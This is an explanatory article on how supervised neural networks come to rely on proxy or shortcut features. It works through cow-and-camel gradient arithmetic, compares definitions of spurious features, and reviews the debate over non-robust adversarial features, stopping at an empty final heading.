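# How supervised learning on finite data leads neural networks to rely on proxy features

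## How a network builds a detection rule from labelled examples

In supervised learning, a program learns a task from examples labelled with the right answer. For example, someone labels photographs "cow" or "camel" and runs a procedure that adjusts a neural network until its answers mostly match the labels. In a review of deep learning for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) described supervised learning as the most common form of machine learning.

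The people who label the photographs have an intended concept in mind, such as "there is a cow in this picture", but they record only the answer. The network can learn to produce that answer from any property of the photographs that correlates with it. Grass is one such property, because most photographed cows stand on it. It is a proxy feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't always match the intended concept, since a cow on a beach is still a cow. Papers also call proxy features "shortcuts" or "spurious features". Networks come to rely on them through the ordinary mechanics of training, which are simple enough to work through by hand.

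A label contains little information. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton point out in *Deep Learning for AI* (2021) that a label for one of N categories conveys, on average, at most log2(N) bits. With two categories, 2,000 labelled photographs therefore supply at most 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes, roughly the size of two or three sentences of plain text. Each label applies to the photograph as a whole, not specifically to the animal in it.

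### The loss and the gradient

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an input x (for a photograph, the brightness values of the pixels) and returns a score f(x). With two categories, the label y can be written as +1 for cow and -1 for camel. A positive score then means "cow", a negative score means "camel", and a score further from zero means a more confident answer. LeCun and colleagues compare the weights to knobs that define the machine's input–output function; a typical deep-learning system of 2015 could already have hundreds of millions of them. Once training stops, the weights are fixed, and the resulting function from input to answer is the network's detection rule.

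Training needs a single number to push down. That number is the training loss, an average penalty for wrong or unsure answers on the training examples. A standard penalty for two categories is the logistic loss, which Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, write as

log(1 + exp(-y f(x)))

The product y f(x) is the margin. It is positive when the network's answer is right, and a more confident right answer has a larger margin. The penalty is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.05 at +3, and 3.05 at -3, where the network is confident but wrong.

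In this formula, the loss depends on the photograph only through its score. Two networks whose scores match on every training photograph therefore have the same training loss, even if one computes its scores from legs and humps and the other from the colour of the ground.

Gradient descent lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. For each weight, it computes how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased by a tiny amount. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the move. Most people use a stochastic version, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples and repeats the process over many batches until the average loss stops falling.

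For the logistic loss, the derivative with respect to the score is -y r, where

r = 1 / (1 + exp(y f(x)))

The quantity r is the probability that the network, read as a probability model, assigns to the wrong label. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.05 at a margin of +3 and about 0.95 at -3. So an example has a large effect on the weights when the network gets it wrong, and almost none when the network already gets it confidently right.

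### The first step on cows and camels

The standard illustration in this literature is a network that learns to tell cows from camels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) introduced it as a thought experiment, though people sometimes cite it as an experiment that was actually run. Most cow pictures come from green pastures and most camel pictures from deserts, so the network can reduce its training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. The example is useful because the arithmetic can be worked out in full.

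Suppose the training set has equal numbers of cows and camels, and the network receives only two inputs per picture, each +1 or -1. One is animal shape (+1 for cow-like, -1 for camel-like), and the other is background (+1 for grass, -1 for sand). Shape agrees with the label in 90% of the pictures, because it is a crude outline measurement that an odd pose or a fence in the way sometimes spoils. Background agrees with the label in 95%. The errors are independent. Kamath and colleagues study this set-up in general form, with one probability of disagreement for each input; here those probabilities are 0.10 and 0.05. Other test problems also have a tight link between animal and background. In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021), the background fits the animal in 95%, 97% or 99% of cases, depending on the simulated source of the data.

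The simplest possible network takes a weighted sum:

f(x) = w_shape × shape + w_background × background

Applying the chain rule to the logistic loss, one step of gradient descent changes each weight by

learning rate × average of (r × y × input)

Both weights start at zero, so every score is zero and r is 0.5 for every picture. With a learning rate of 1, each weight's first step is therefore half the average product of its input and the label. That product is +1 when the input agrees with the label and -1 when it disagrees, so the average is 0.90 - 0.10 = 0.80 for shape and 0.95 - 0.05 = 0.90 for background. The first step sets the shape weight to 0.40 and the background weight to 0.45.

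This single step brings the average loss down from 0.69 to 0.41, and it already settles what the network answers:

| Inputs that agree with the label | Share of pictures | Margin after one step | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 85.5% | +0.85 | right |
| Background only | 9.5% | +0.05 | right |
| Shape only | 4.5% | -0.05 | wrong |
| Neither | 0.5% | -0.85 | wrong |

When shape and background disagree, the background's slightly larger weight decides the score, so the sign of the score matches the background in every picture. A cow-shaped animal on sand is classified as a camel. The background weight stays larger as training continues. The second step adds 0.23 to the shape weight and 0.28 to the background weight, and with enough further steps they settle near 2.20 and 2.94.

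Nothing in the formula marks shape as the meaning of the label. The calculation would be the same if the two inputs were named "column 1" and "column 2", and a person who saw only those columns couldn't tell which one the labellers cared about. Gradient descent uses neither the input names nor the labellers' knowledge of what the label means.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned this observation into a definition. For them a feature is any function from the input to a number, whether or not a person could name it or see it. They rescale each feature to have mean zero and variance one, and they count it as useful if its average product with the label is positive. In the cow and camel data that puts shape at 0.80 and background at 0.90, the same numbers that drove the first step. Minimising the ordinary classification loss,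 they argue, draws no other distinction among features. A tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other feature that predicts equally well. (That is exact for the first step from zero and for the simple linear loss in their paper. On later steps r differs from picture to picture, so what an input gains also depends on what the other inputs have already explained.)

### Features as products of training

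The example is simplified because the network receives shape and background as ready-made inputs, whereas a real network receives pixels. Those pixels have to be turned into features, and for most of the field's history people designed those features by hand.

Building a pattern-recognition system used to take "careful engineering and considerable domain expertise", as LeCun and colleagues put it. Engineers designed a feature extractor that turned the raw image into a list of measurements, and a fairly simple classifier then learned how to weigh them. The extractor was needed because a classifier that only weighs pixels cannot group together two Samoyeds (white, wolf-like dogs) in different poses while separating a Samoyed from a white wolf in the same pose against the same background. It needs measurements that are sensitive to small differences between categories but not to large, irrelevant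 ones, such as changes in pose and lighting.

Designing features by hand gave people some control over what the classifier could use. An engineer who supplied leg length and neck angle, but no measure of ground colour, removed the most direct way for the classifier to use grass as a sign of a cow. A hand-designed texture measurement could still detect grass, but anyone could read the list of features.

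In end-to-end training, engineers don't give the network a list of features to detect. The network turns raw input into a final answer through many layers, and training adjusts the weights in all of them to reduce a single loss computed on that answer. In a typical image network, the early layers learn to respond to edges, later ones to arrangements of edges, and later ones still to parts of objects and whole objects. The approach took over computer vision after a convolutional network (a kind that scans the same small detectors across the whole image) almost halved the error rate in the 2012 ImageNet competition, a contest in sorting photographs into a thousand categories. *Deep Learning for AI* describes how vision researchers then rapidly abandoned hand-engineered approaches.

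At NVIDIA, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a nine-layer network with about 250,000 parameters to turn images from a front-facing camera into steering commands. They used about 72 hours of recorded driving and minimised the mean squared difference between the network's command and the human driver's, which they adjusted for images they had artificially shifted or rotated. Nobody labelled roads, lane markings or kerbs. When the team gave the trained network an image of an unpaved road, the activity in its first two layers traced the road's outline, while an image of a forest with no road produced mostly noise. On a typical trip in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns. The team had meant the convolutional layers to extract features and the last layers to act as a controller,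 but they noted that end-to-end training does not clearly separate the two jobs.

The network developed road detectors because they helped to predict steering, and other features helped too. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for finding which parts of an image most influence the steering output. These included lane markings, road edges and other cars, as one would hope, but also bushes lining the edge of the road. The team presented this as a strength, since few engineers would have thought to program a rule about bushes, and they are right where bushes line the road. A cow detector can come to rely on grass in the same way, because grass helps to predict which training images are labelled "cow".

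### How one hidden unit turns into a detector

To see where such detectors come from, it is enough to add one layer. Take a network with a row of hidden units between input and score:

f(x) = a_1 φ(w_1·x) + a_2 φ(w_2·x) + ... + a_m φ(w_m·x)

Each hidden unit i takes a weighted sum of the inputs, w_i·x, and passes it through the function φ(z) = max(0, z), so the unit outputs zero when the sum is negative. When the unit is active, it raises the score towards "cow" if its outgoing weight a_i is positive and lowers it towards "camel" if a_i is negative.

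The gradient for w_i comes from following a small change through the network. A change in w_i changes the unit's sum, at a rate given by the input x. The sum changes the unit's output, at a rate φ' that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The output changes the score at rate a_i, and the score changes the loss at rate -y r. The chain rule multiplies these rates:

gradient for w_i = -average of (r × y × a_i × φ'(w_i·x) × x)

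Gradient descent changes a network's weights in the direction that reduces the loss. In a network trained to tell cows from camels, a unit with a positive outgoing weight to the "cow" score learns from both kinds of picture. Each cow picture that activates the unit moves its incoming weights towards that picture's input values, and each camel picture that activates it moves them away. Pictures the network still gets wrong have the largest effect. When these updates are averaged, what the cow and camel pictures have in common cancels and the differences between them accumulate, whether they are in the hooves or the grass.

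In the cow and camel data, one training step can turn a weak detector of cows on sand into a detector of cows on grass. Suppose a unit has outgoing weight 0.5 and small random starting weights of 0.02 on shape and -0.01 on background. Its output is then 0.03 for cow shapes on sand, 0.01 for cow shapes on grass, and zero for camel shapes. If the other units also start small, every score is near zero and r is close to 0.5 for every picture. In the half of the pictures that switch the unit on, y times the input averages 0.80 for shape and 0.90 for background. The other half contribute zero, so the averages over all pictures are 0.40 and 0.45. Multiplying these by r and by the outgoing weight gives a first step, at learning rate 1, of about 0.10 on shape and 0.11 on background. The unit's weights are now 0.12 and 0.10, so its output is about 0.22 for a cow shape on grass and under 0.02 for a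 cow shape on sand.

Wherever a unit starts, it gets nearly the same push as every other unit, scaled by its own outgoing weight, because this data set is symmetric between cows and camels. Units with a negative outgoing weight move towards camels on sand. Something similar holds in much larger two-layer networks. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022) proves that the first gradient step on the hidden weights is close to a rank-one matrix, so all the units move along nearly the same line, and that line carries information about the training labels. If the learning rate is too small for the size of the network, this step leaves the features practically unchanged.

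Each training step also changes the outgoing weights, adding to each a_i the learning rate times the average of r × y × φ(w_i·x). A unit whose activity agrees with the label therefore contributes more to the score, and its larger a_i in turn speeds up the unit's own move towards the label. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) describes this early feedback as a coupled power iteration on the matrix of average products between labels and features. Power iteration means repeatedly multiplying by the same matrix, which makes the strongest direction outgrow the rest. In a deeper network, the same account applies to each layer, with the previous layer's output replacing x and the error signal from the layers above replacing a_i, y and r. Backpropagation computes this error signal by working backwards from the output.

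Researchers don't yet know how far this picture extends. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) models training from very small weights as a repeated two-step process. Dormant units turn towards whatever direction would be most useful, then one becomes active and the active units readjust. The loss drops suddenly with each new feature, and the order in which features are learned matters a good deal for proxies. The proof that this model matches real gradient descent covers one simplified class of networks, in the limit of vanishing starting weights and tiny steps. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) still calls the theory of feature learning incomplete, and notes that in some settings the features are often "stuck" at their starting values. The gradient formula nevertheless holds for every unit at every step, and y is the only term in it that comes from the people who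 set the task.

### What a high test score certifies

After training, researchers usually measure the network's accuracy on examples it has not seen. In the standard version, they split the available data at random into a training set and a test set, so that both are drawn in the same way from the same source. This is a same-source test, known technically as an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test.

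A high score on unseen test examples from the same source as the training data shows that the network has not merely memorised its training examples. It also estimates the network's accuracy on further examples from that source. With 1,000 test pictures and a score of 95%, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points. The estimate holds only as long as the source stays the same, which *Deep Learning for AI* calls unrealistic outside the laboratory. The score also measures only how often the answers are right, not which feature the network used to produce them.

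In the cow and camel data this second limit is severe. The network after one step, which follows the background in every picture, scores 95% on a same-source test, while a rule that used shape alone would score 90%. Anyone choosing by test score would pick the background rule, and no rule built on these two inputs can beat it. Its weakness appears only on a shifted test, in which the link between background and label is weaker, absent or reversed. The background rule's score falls to 50% if cows and camels are equally likely to stand on grass, and to zero if every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass, while the shape rule scores 90% on all of these tests.

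In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but guessed at random once the researchers controlled for location. At least three rules fit the training data: the shape of the object, its position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on pictures from the same source cannot show which rule the network learned. In *Shortcuts*, a plainer account in The Gradient, three of the researchers write that such tests require "only a weak form of generalization".

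A network can score well using features that people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and made a barely noticeable change to each training image so that an existing network would assign it to a different, randomly picked category. They then relabelled the image with that category, so the new training set looked mislabelled to a person. A fresh network trained on it scored 63.3% on the unaltered test photographs, compared with 95.3% for training on the original data and 10% for guessing. Some of that score could have come from traces of visible features introduced by the changes. To test this, a second version gave all the images in each category the label of one fixed other category, so that visible features pointed to the wrong answer. The network still scored 43.7%.

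## What makes a feature a proxy rather than the intended concept

Grass is a proxy for "cow" only because people want a cow detector and may use it on pictures taken at the beach. Neither fact appears in the training data. Researchers have proposed several definitions of a proxy feature. Grass is a proxy under all of them, but they differ on other cases, some of which matter in medicine.

### Four nested sets of rules

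Geirhos and colleagues start with all possible detection rules and narrow them in three steps. They illustrate the steps with their example of stars and moons, where each shape appeared only in its own corners of the training pictures.

The full set includes rules that don't work at all, such as one that answers "star" whenever a picture contains a white pixel. Moons have white pixels too, so this rule calls every picture a star. The narrower set of rules that fit the training pictures excludes it, but includes a lookup table that stores each training picture with its label and guesses on all others. The next set excludes the lookup table because it fails a same-source test, but includes rules based on shape, on location and on the number of white pixels. The smallest set contains only the intended rule, which here is the shape rule because it keeps working when stars and moons swap corners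 or change size.

Geirhos and colleagues classify features as uninformative, overfitting, shortcut or intended, depending on the step at which the rules that use them fail.

Their network learned location. It was fully connected, with a separate weight for every pixel position. A weighted sum with positive weights in two corners and negative weights in the other two would be enough to solve the training task. They note that a convolutional network would have ruled out this shortcut because it applies the same detectors everywhere. So a network's design can prevent it from using a proxy that another network learns from the same data.

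The nesting holds in this example because shape predicts the label perfectly. In the cow and camel data of the previous section, the shape rule gets 10% of the training pictures wrong and the background rule only 5%. Requiring 95% accuracy on the training data would exclude the intended rule and keep the proxy.

### Rival definitions

Under one definition, implied by the nested sets, a proxy feature supports rules that pass a same-source test but fail a shifted one. This definition is easy to apply, but which proxies it identifies depends on the choice of shifted test. For example, varying the size of the moons exposes a rule that counts white pixels, but not a rule based on location if the moons stay in their corners.

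Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, replace the single test with a whole class of data sources, which they call domains. They judge each rule by its error on the domain where it does worst, and pick the rule whose worst error is smallest:

h* = arg min over rules h of [ max over domains D of error_D(h) ]

The features that h* uses are the intended ones ("invariant", in their terms), and the features it ignores are spurious. In the cow and camel data, suppose that shape agrees with the label in 90% of pictures in every domain, while the background agrees with it in 0% to 100% of pictures, depending on the domain. The shape rule's worst error is then 10% and the background rule's is 100%, so h* uses shape. If the background's agreement instead varies only from 91% to 99%, the background rule's worst error is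 9%, so h* uses the background and shape becomes the spurious feature. The definition is exact, but applying it requires deciding how far the link between background and label might weaken.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) defines a feature as spurious if, during training but not in deployment, it adds information about the label beyond what the core feature supplies. The cow and camel data fit this definition well. In training, a cow-shaped animal is a cow 90% of the time. Knowing the background changes that to 99.4% on grass and 32% on sand. If the network is used where cows and camels are equally likely to stand on grass, the figure is 90% on either background, so the background no longer adds information.

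Tanaka and colleagues tried to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a given problem. Both algorithms search for the lowest value of a function using only the order of the values they find, not their size. The predictor, however, received features that depended on size. When Tanaka and colleagues stretched the values in the test problems without changing their order, the algorithms behaved exactly as before, but the predictor's R² (the share of variation in the outcome that its predictions account for) fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A predictor restricted to features that the stretching couldn't affect had an R² of 0.45 both before and after the stretching.

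In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue that a feature should be easy to learn as well as misleading to count as a shortcut. Their formula measures only how misleading it is. It takes pairs of examples that match in one feature and differ in another, and subtracts how often they share a label from how often the network gives them the same answer. For example, two stars, one in a star corner and one in a moon corner, share a label, but a network that follows location gives them different answers, so the pair scores -1. A star and a moon in the same corner have different labels but get the same answer, so they score +1. The "shortcut bias" of location relative to shape is half the gap between the average scores for these two kinds of pair. It is 1, the maximum, for this network and 0 for one that follows shape.

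The formula counts many features as shortcuts. Li and colleagues prove that if a perfectly correct feature exists, any network that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has at least one shortcut feature. The network's own answer usually qualifies, because it can differ between examples with the same label and match between examples with different labels. By this measure, a network that has memorised its training set also relies on a shortcut. Ease of learning seems more useful for explaining why a network picks up a proxy than for defining one, since a feature that was hard to learn harms the network's predictions just as much once it stops predicting the label.

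Li and colleagues also describe a causal definition, which they credit to Bellamy and colleagues (2022), under which a feature is a shortcut if its correlation with the label is not causal and so becomes unreliable when the process that generates the data changes. On the strictest reading, any feature that does not cause the label is a proxy.

The table applies these definitions to four cases. In the grass case and the first location case, the network is used where the link that held in training no longer holds.

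| A proxy is a feature that... | Grass, for cows | Location, for stars and moons | Location, if the layout never changes | A sign that a disease always produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fails on a shifted test (Geirhos and colleagues) | proxy | proxy | not a proxy | not a proxy |
| the best worst-case rule ignores (Nagarajan and colleagues) | proxy | proxy | undecided | not a proxy |
| adds information only in training (Tanaka and colleagues) | proxy | not a proxy | not a proxy | not a proxy |
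| misleads the network on conflicting pairs (Li and colleagues) | proxy | proxy | undecided | not a proxy |
| doesn't cause the label (strict causal reading) | proxy | proxy | proxy | proxy |

The information-based definition doesn't count location as spurious in the stars and moons example, even though the network relied on it and failed as a result. Shape determines the label in every training picture, so location adds no information. This gap matters because Nagarajan and colleagues show that networks rely on spurious features even in tasks where the intended feature predicts the label perfectly. A link that reverses in deployment is also a problem for the definition. If every cow there stands on sand and every camel on grass, the background identifies the animal perfectly, so it still carries extra information and strictly isn't spurious.

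### Symptoms, context and proxies that never fail

The strict causal reading is wrong because it counts some intended features as proxies. The shadow that pneumonia produces on a chest X-ray is an effect of the disease, not a cause, yet it is what a doctor wants a network to look for. Similarly, a cow's outline doesn't make the animal a cow, but a network that classifies photographs is meant to use it.

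One way to tell whether a feature is a proxy is to ask whether the process that connects the concept to it will still operate where people use the network. This is more useful than asking whether there is a causal link in either direction. Cows stand on grass because they eat it, so by that test grass would not count as a proxy for cows. Pneumonia should produce shadows in the lungs of patients at any hospital. A drip stand beside the bed may also be there because of the pneumonia, but only if a doctor has already started treatment. A network that relies on the drip stand will miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. A marker that shows which hospital took the X-ray has an even weaker connection to pneumonia, since the disease didn't put it there.

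Context is harder to classify, because people use it too. Geirhos and colleagues note that people react faster to objects in their expected surroundings, but missing context affects their answers much less than a network's. One reason may be that people get more reliable information from shape. In the cow and camel example, if shape matches the label in only 90% of pictures, a cow-shaped animal on sand has a 32% probability of being a cow, so "camel" is the better guess if the training proportions still hold. If shape matched the label in 99.9% of pictures, the probability would be 98%, and the background would hardly matter. Someone who sees the animal clearly can therefore use grass as a hint and still recognise a cow on a beach.

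A feature can cause the same trouble even when it is part of the concept. Texture is a real attribute of cats and elephants, but Geirhos and colleagues show that standard networks classify a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. The networks rely on texture as if it alone defined the animal. Whether such a feature counts as a proxy depends on how much a rule relies on it and whether other features can override it.

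It makes sense to call a feature a proxy only relative to a stated use. Suppose a printing firm uses a network to sort cards, and its press always puts stars in the same two corners. A rule based on location sorts every card correctly. It would be odd to call that rule a mistake, and it might even be more reliable than recognizing the star itself when a star is smudged. If the firm changes its layout, location becomes a proxy even though the network has not changed.

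### Overfitting, label noise and proxy labels

Networks also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with proxy features, and the remedies differ.

An overfitted network has learned details of its particular training examples, such as a scratch that happens to appear on three of the cow photographs. Testing it on new photographs from the same source reveals the problem, because they don't have the scratch. A network that relies on a proxy such as grass passes this test because grass appears in the new photographs too.

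If label noise is random, no feature of the input predicts which labels are wrong, and a network can fit the wrong ones only by memorising individual examples. This can look like reliance on a fragile feature. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built a task with all-black and all-white images, apart from slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. On a brightness scale from -1 to +1, a simple linear rule can withstand a change of up to 0.9 in every pixel. He trained a standard convolutional network on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. Overall brightness was the only useful feature in the task, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels.

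Labelling errors that follow a pattern, unlike random errors, can make a proxy predict the recorded label better than the intended concept does. If hurried labellers write "cow" for anything standing in a field, the label no longer matches what people want to know, and grass predicts it better than the animal does.

In the extreme case, the label itself is only a proxy for the goal. A well-known example comes from Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), who studied an algorithm that used health cost as a stand-in for health need. If two patients are equally ill but a health system has spent less on one of them, even a network that predicts cost perfectly would rank that patient as less needy, because its labels record cost rather than need.

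Amazon's hiring tool, which Geirhos and colleagues discuss, was trained with past human hiring decisions as labels, and these are at best a stand-in for how good a candidate is. The tool learned to use gender as a strong predictor of those decisions. Removing applicants' names didn't help, because the tool could infer gender from other details, such as the names of all-women colleges. Gender was therefore a proxy feature for anyone who wanted to find strong candidates, though it may have predicted past recruiters' decisions quite accurately.

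The two problems call for different fixes. Adding photographs of cows on beaches to the training set weakens the link between grass and the label "cow". But adding more patients with recorded costs does not change the gap between cost and need, and a test that scores predictions against recorded cost can't reveal that gap, whichever patients it includes. Fixing the second problem requires measuring health need directly, at least for a sample of patients.

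### Features that people can't see

A person can point to grass, a corner or an outline. Ilyas and colleagues, who count any function of the input as a feature, showed that networks also use features that people can't see. They divide useful features by what happens when an adversary changes the input slightly. A useful feature f is robust if it still agrees with the label on average after the worst permitted change δ:

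average of [ min over δ of y × f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if it fails this condition even when γ is zero. Such a feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but an imperceptible change to the image can make it indicate the wrong category.

Their experiment with relabelled images, from the previous section, tests whether non-robust features alone are enough to classify images. To alter each image, the team ran gradient descent on the pixels instead of the weights, which lowered an ordinary network's loss for the new label (the target) while keeping the change too small to notice. They also ran the experiment on a second collection of photographs, with even higher scores on ordinary test images:

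| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, one fixed target per category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Suppose the fixed target for dogs is "frog". A network that learns what the dogs visibly look like will label new dogs as frogs and score near zero. To recognise new dogs as dogs, it has to learn from the faint "dog" pattern added to images of another animal.

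These scores are also evidence against overfitting as the explanation. If the changes had only exploited quirks of the first network, the fresh network would have learned patterns that don't help on ordinary images. In the reverse experiment, the team built a training set that kept mainly the features used by a network trained to resist such changes. Ordinary training on this set produced a network that had good accuracy and was much more resistant than usual, so the fragility depends partly on the data.

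### The dispute over whether these features are useful

Several researchers published replies in the online journal Distill. In one, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the small changes had carried traces of visible features into the altered images. To test this, he trained a linear classifier on only ten features that were robust by construction. Trained on the random-target set, it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images, well above the 10% expected from guessing, so some visible information had leaked in. Trained on the fixed-target set, it scored 6.81%, below chance. The 63.3% result therefore calls for some caution, but this objection does not undermine the 43.7% result.

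Nakkiran showed that the outcome depends on how one makes the changes. He searched for changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained on the same task, still gave the right answer. These changes fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for changes made in the standard way. When he repeated the fixed-target experiment with them, the fresh network scored only 2.5% on the true labels, compared with 23.7% for the standard method in his set-up. So some imperceptible changes carry no useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the resulting images "adversarial bugs".

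He also objected to the definition. He argued that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real data, so every data set has non-robust features and we learn nothing about the data by finding them. This follows from allowing any function to count as a feature. For example, one can add a term to a good shape detector that is zero on real photographs but changes sharply under some tiny artificial change.

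In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept much of this. They say they meant to claim only that some such vulnerability comes from useful features, not all of it. They also agree that their formal definition admits artificial combinations of a robust feature and a useless fragile one. However, learning those combinations wouldn't help a network in their experiment. With fixed targets, altering the image would flip only the useless part, while the robust part would teach the network the wrong category.

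Their reply to another critic, who had trained networks on wrongly labelled data, returns to ordinary proxies. Suppose a mediocre network labels green pictures "frog", including one of a horse in a field. A new network trained on those labels learns that green means frog. This rule mislabels the horse but still does better than guessing on ordinary photographs. The training labels would look like nonsense to a person who can't see the green.

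*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) later challenged the description of non-robust features as useful. Li, Wang and colleagues trained networks on images that held only robust or only non-robust features, using four methods. One was supervised learning, and the other three learned from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches. A simple classifier then used what each network had learned. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with normal images and took the worst result across the four methods. On CIFAR-10, this was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular way of learning. However, the non-robust features came from networks trained with labels, which may partly explain why they suit supervised learning. The study also sets a new standard for usefulness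 by requiring features to work across all four methods, so it does not contradict the finding that non-robust features help a supervised network predict labels.

Medical images give a more direct test of whether they are proxies. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five medical data sets. Networks trained only on the faint patterns reached 59.24% on tissue images, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. (These figures weight every category equally.) The team also trained networks to resist small changes, which pushed them towards robust features, and compared them with ordinary networks on clean and corrupted images:

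| | Ordinary network, clean | Resistant network, clean | Ordinary network, corrupted | Resistant network, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images | 88.55% | 76.08% | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | 82.90% | 72.60% | 27.72% | 60.90% |

The corruptions included blur, noise and changes in contrast. The resistant network did better on the corrupted images in every data set except the pneumonia X-rays, which made four out of five. By the shifted-test definition, the faint patterns behave like proxies on most of these data sets, because using them improves accuracy on images from the same source but reduces it when the images change. But Mouton and colleagues used small images and artificial corruptions, and they didn't test on scans from other hospitals, which would be closer to the shifts that matter in practice.

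*Natural Jammers* (2026) looks for the same harm in unaltered photographs. It identifies test images that a standard network gets wrong and a robust one gets right, and presents causal evidence that non-robust features are responsible for the errors. The argument depends on that causal evidence, because any two networks that make different mistakes will produce such a set of images.

### Is "intended" in the eye of the beholder?

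One objection is that if a feature is a proxy only because people wanted the network to learn something else, the word seems to describe people's preferences rather than the network. For someone who wanted to detect which corner a shape was in, location would be the intended feature of the stars and moons, and shape would be the proxy. Ilyas and colleagues come close to this view when they call adversarial examples a "human phenomenon" that arises from a notion of similarity people chose. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical treatment, likewise concludes that the patterns behind adversarial examples are useful for predicting labels on natural data, whether or not people can recognise them.

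Geirhos and colleagues grant that the intended rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", but add that people often have clear expectations. A stronger reply is that people choose the goal, but whether a feature tracks the chosen goal is a matter of fact. If the goal is to find cows on any background, a rule based on the background scores 50% when the link between cows and grass disappears. In the algorithm-selection task, the size of the function values is irrelevant because of how the two algorithms work.

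Geirhos and colleagues tell a story about rats that illustrates the same point without a neural network. Rats in a maze seemed to distinguish subtle colours, which was surprising given their poor colour vision. They were actually smelling the paint. Smell worked perfectly well for the rats. The mistake was the researchers' conclusion that the rats could see the colours, which was false whatever the researchers had intended.

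The intended feature also needn't be one a person would use. Geirhos and colleagues point out that in medicine, people may want a network to outperform human experts, and it might do so by using a pattern no radiologist has noticed. That pattern would count as intended if it stayed associated with the disease across hospitals. A pattern people can't see should be tested more carefully, because nobody can judge by eye when it is likely to fail.

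The objection keeps some force where people haven't decided what they want. If a shifted test includes a plastic cow outside a butcher's shop, there is no right answer for it until somebody decides whether it counts as a cow. Geirhos and colleagues therefore require a good shifted test to have a well-defined intended solution. They reject white noise as a test for networks trained on photographs because no answer would be correct. They add that people mostly can't write down the intended rule for complex tasks, which is why they turn to learning from examples.

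## Why a finite set of examples fits many rules

Even a large set of examples fits an enormous number of rules, and some of those rules use a proxy.

### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose each input is a list of ten yes-or-no answers to questions such as "Is there grass?" and "Does the animal have a hump?" There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible inputs. A rule assigns one of two labels to each input, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules. Each labelled example fixes the label for one input and halves the number of rules that fit. After 100 distinct examples, 2^924 rules (a number with 279 digits) still fit perfectly.

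For any input outside those 100, exactly half of the remaining rules answer yes and the other half answer no. This is true even after 1,023 examples, when only two rules are left and they disagree about the last input. Counting the remaining rules therefore gives no reason to expect one answer over the other. The problem is much larger for photographs, since there are 2^784 possible images even at 28 by 28 pixels in black and white.

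Networks generalise in practice because their design, their starting weights and gradient descent make some of these rules far easier to reach than others. Together these factors form a network's inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning procedure arrive at one rule rather than another when both fit the data. Because many rules fit the data, something other than the data must determine which one a network learns, but this doesn't mean that the network will learn a bad one.

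A network can fit its training data using a proxy because the proxy matches the labels by chance, because the data lacks cases where the proxy fails, or because those cases are so rare that the network can memorise them. More data helps with only some of these problems.

### Features that match by chance

If a million features have values set by coin flips, unrelated to the label, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten labels perfectly, so about 977 of them will. With 20 labels, about one will, and with 30 labels, the chance that any does is less than one in a thousand. One more label is enough to offset a doubling of the number of features.

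A network can come to rely on a feature that matches the labels imperfectly. With 100 labels, about 39 of the million features agree with at least 70. With 1,000 labels, even the best-matching feature agrees with only about 57% of them. Features that match weakly on their own can still fit the labels in combination, since a weighted sum of more than 100 random features can usually reproduce any 100 labels exactly.

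Chance matches are a form of overfitting, so a same-source test exposes them. Collecting more examples also gets rid of them.

### Cases that are missing

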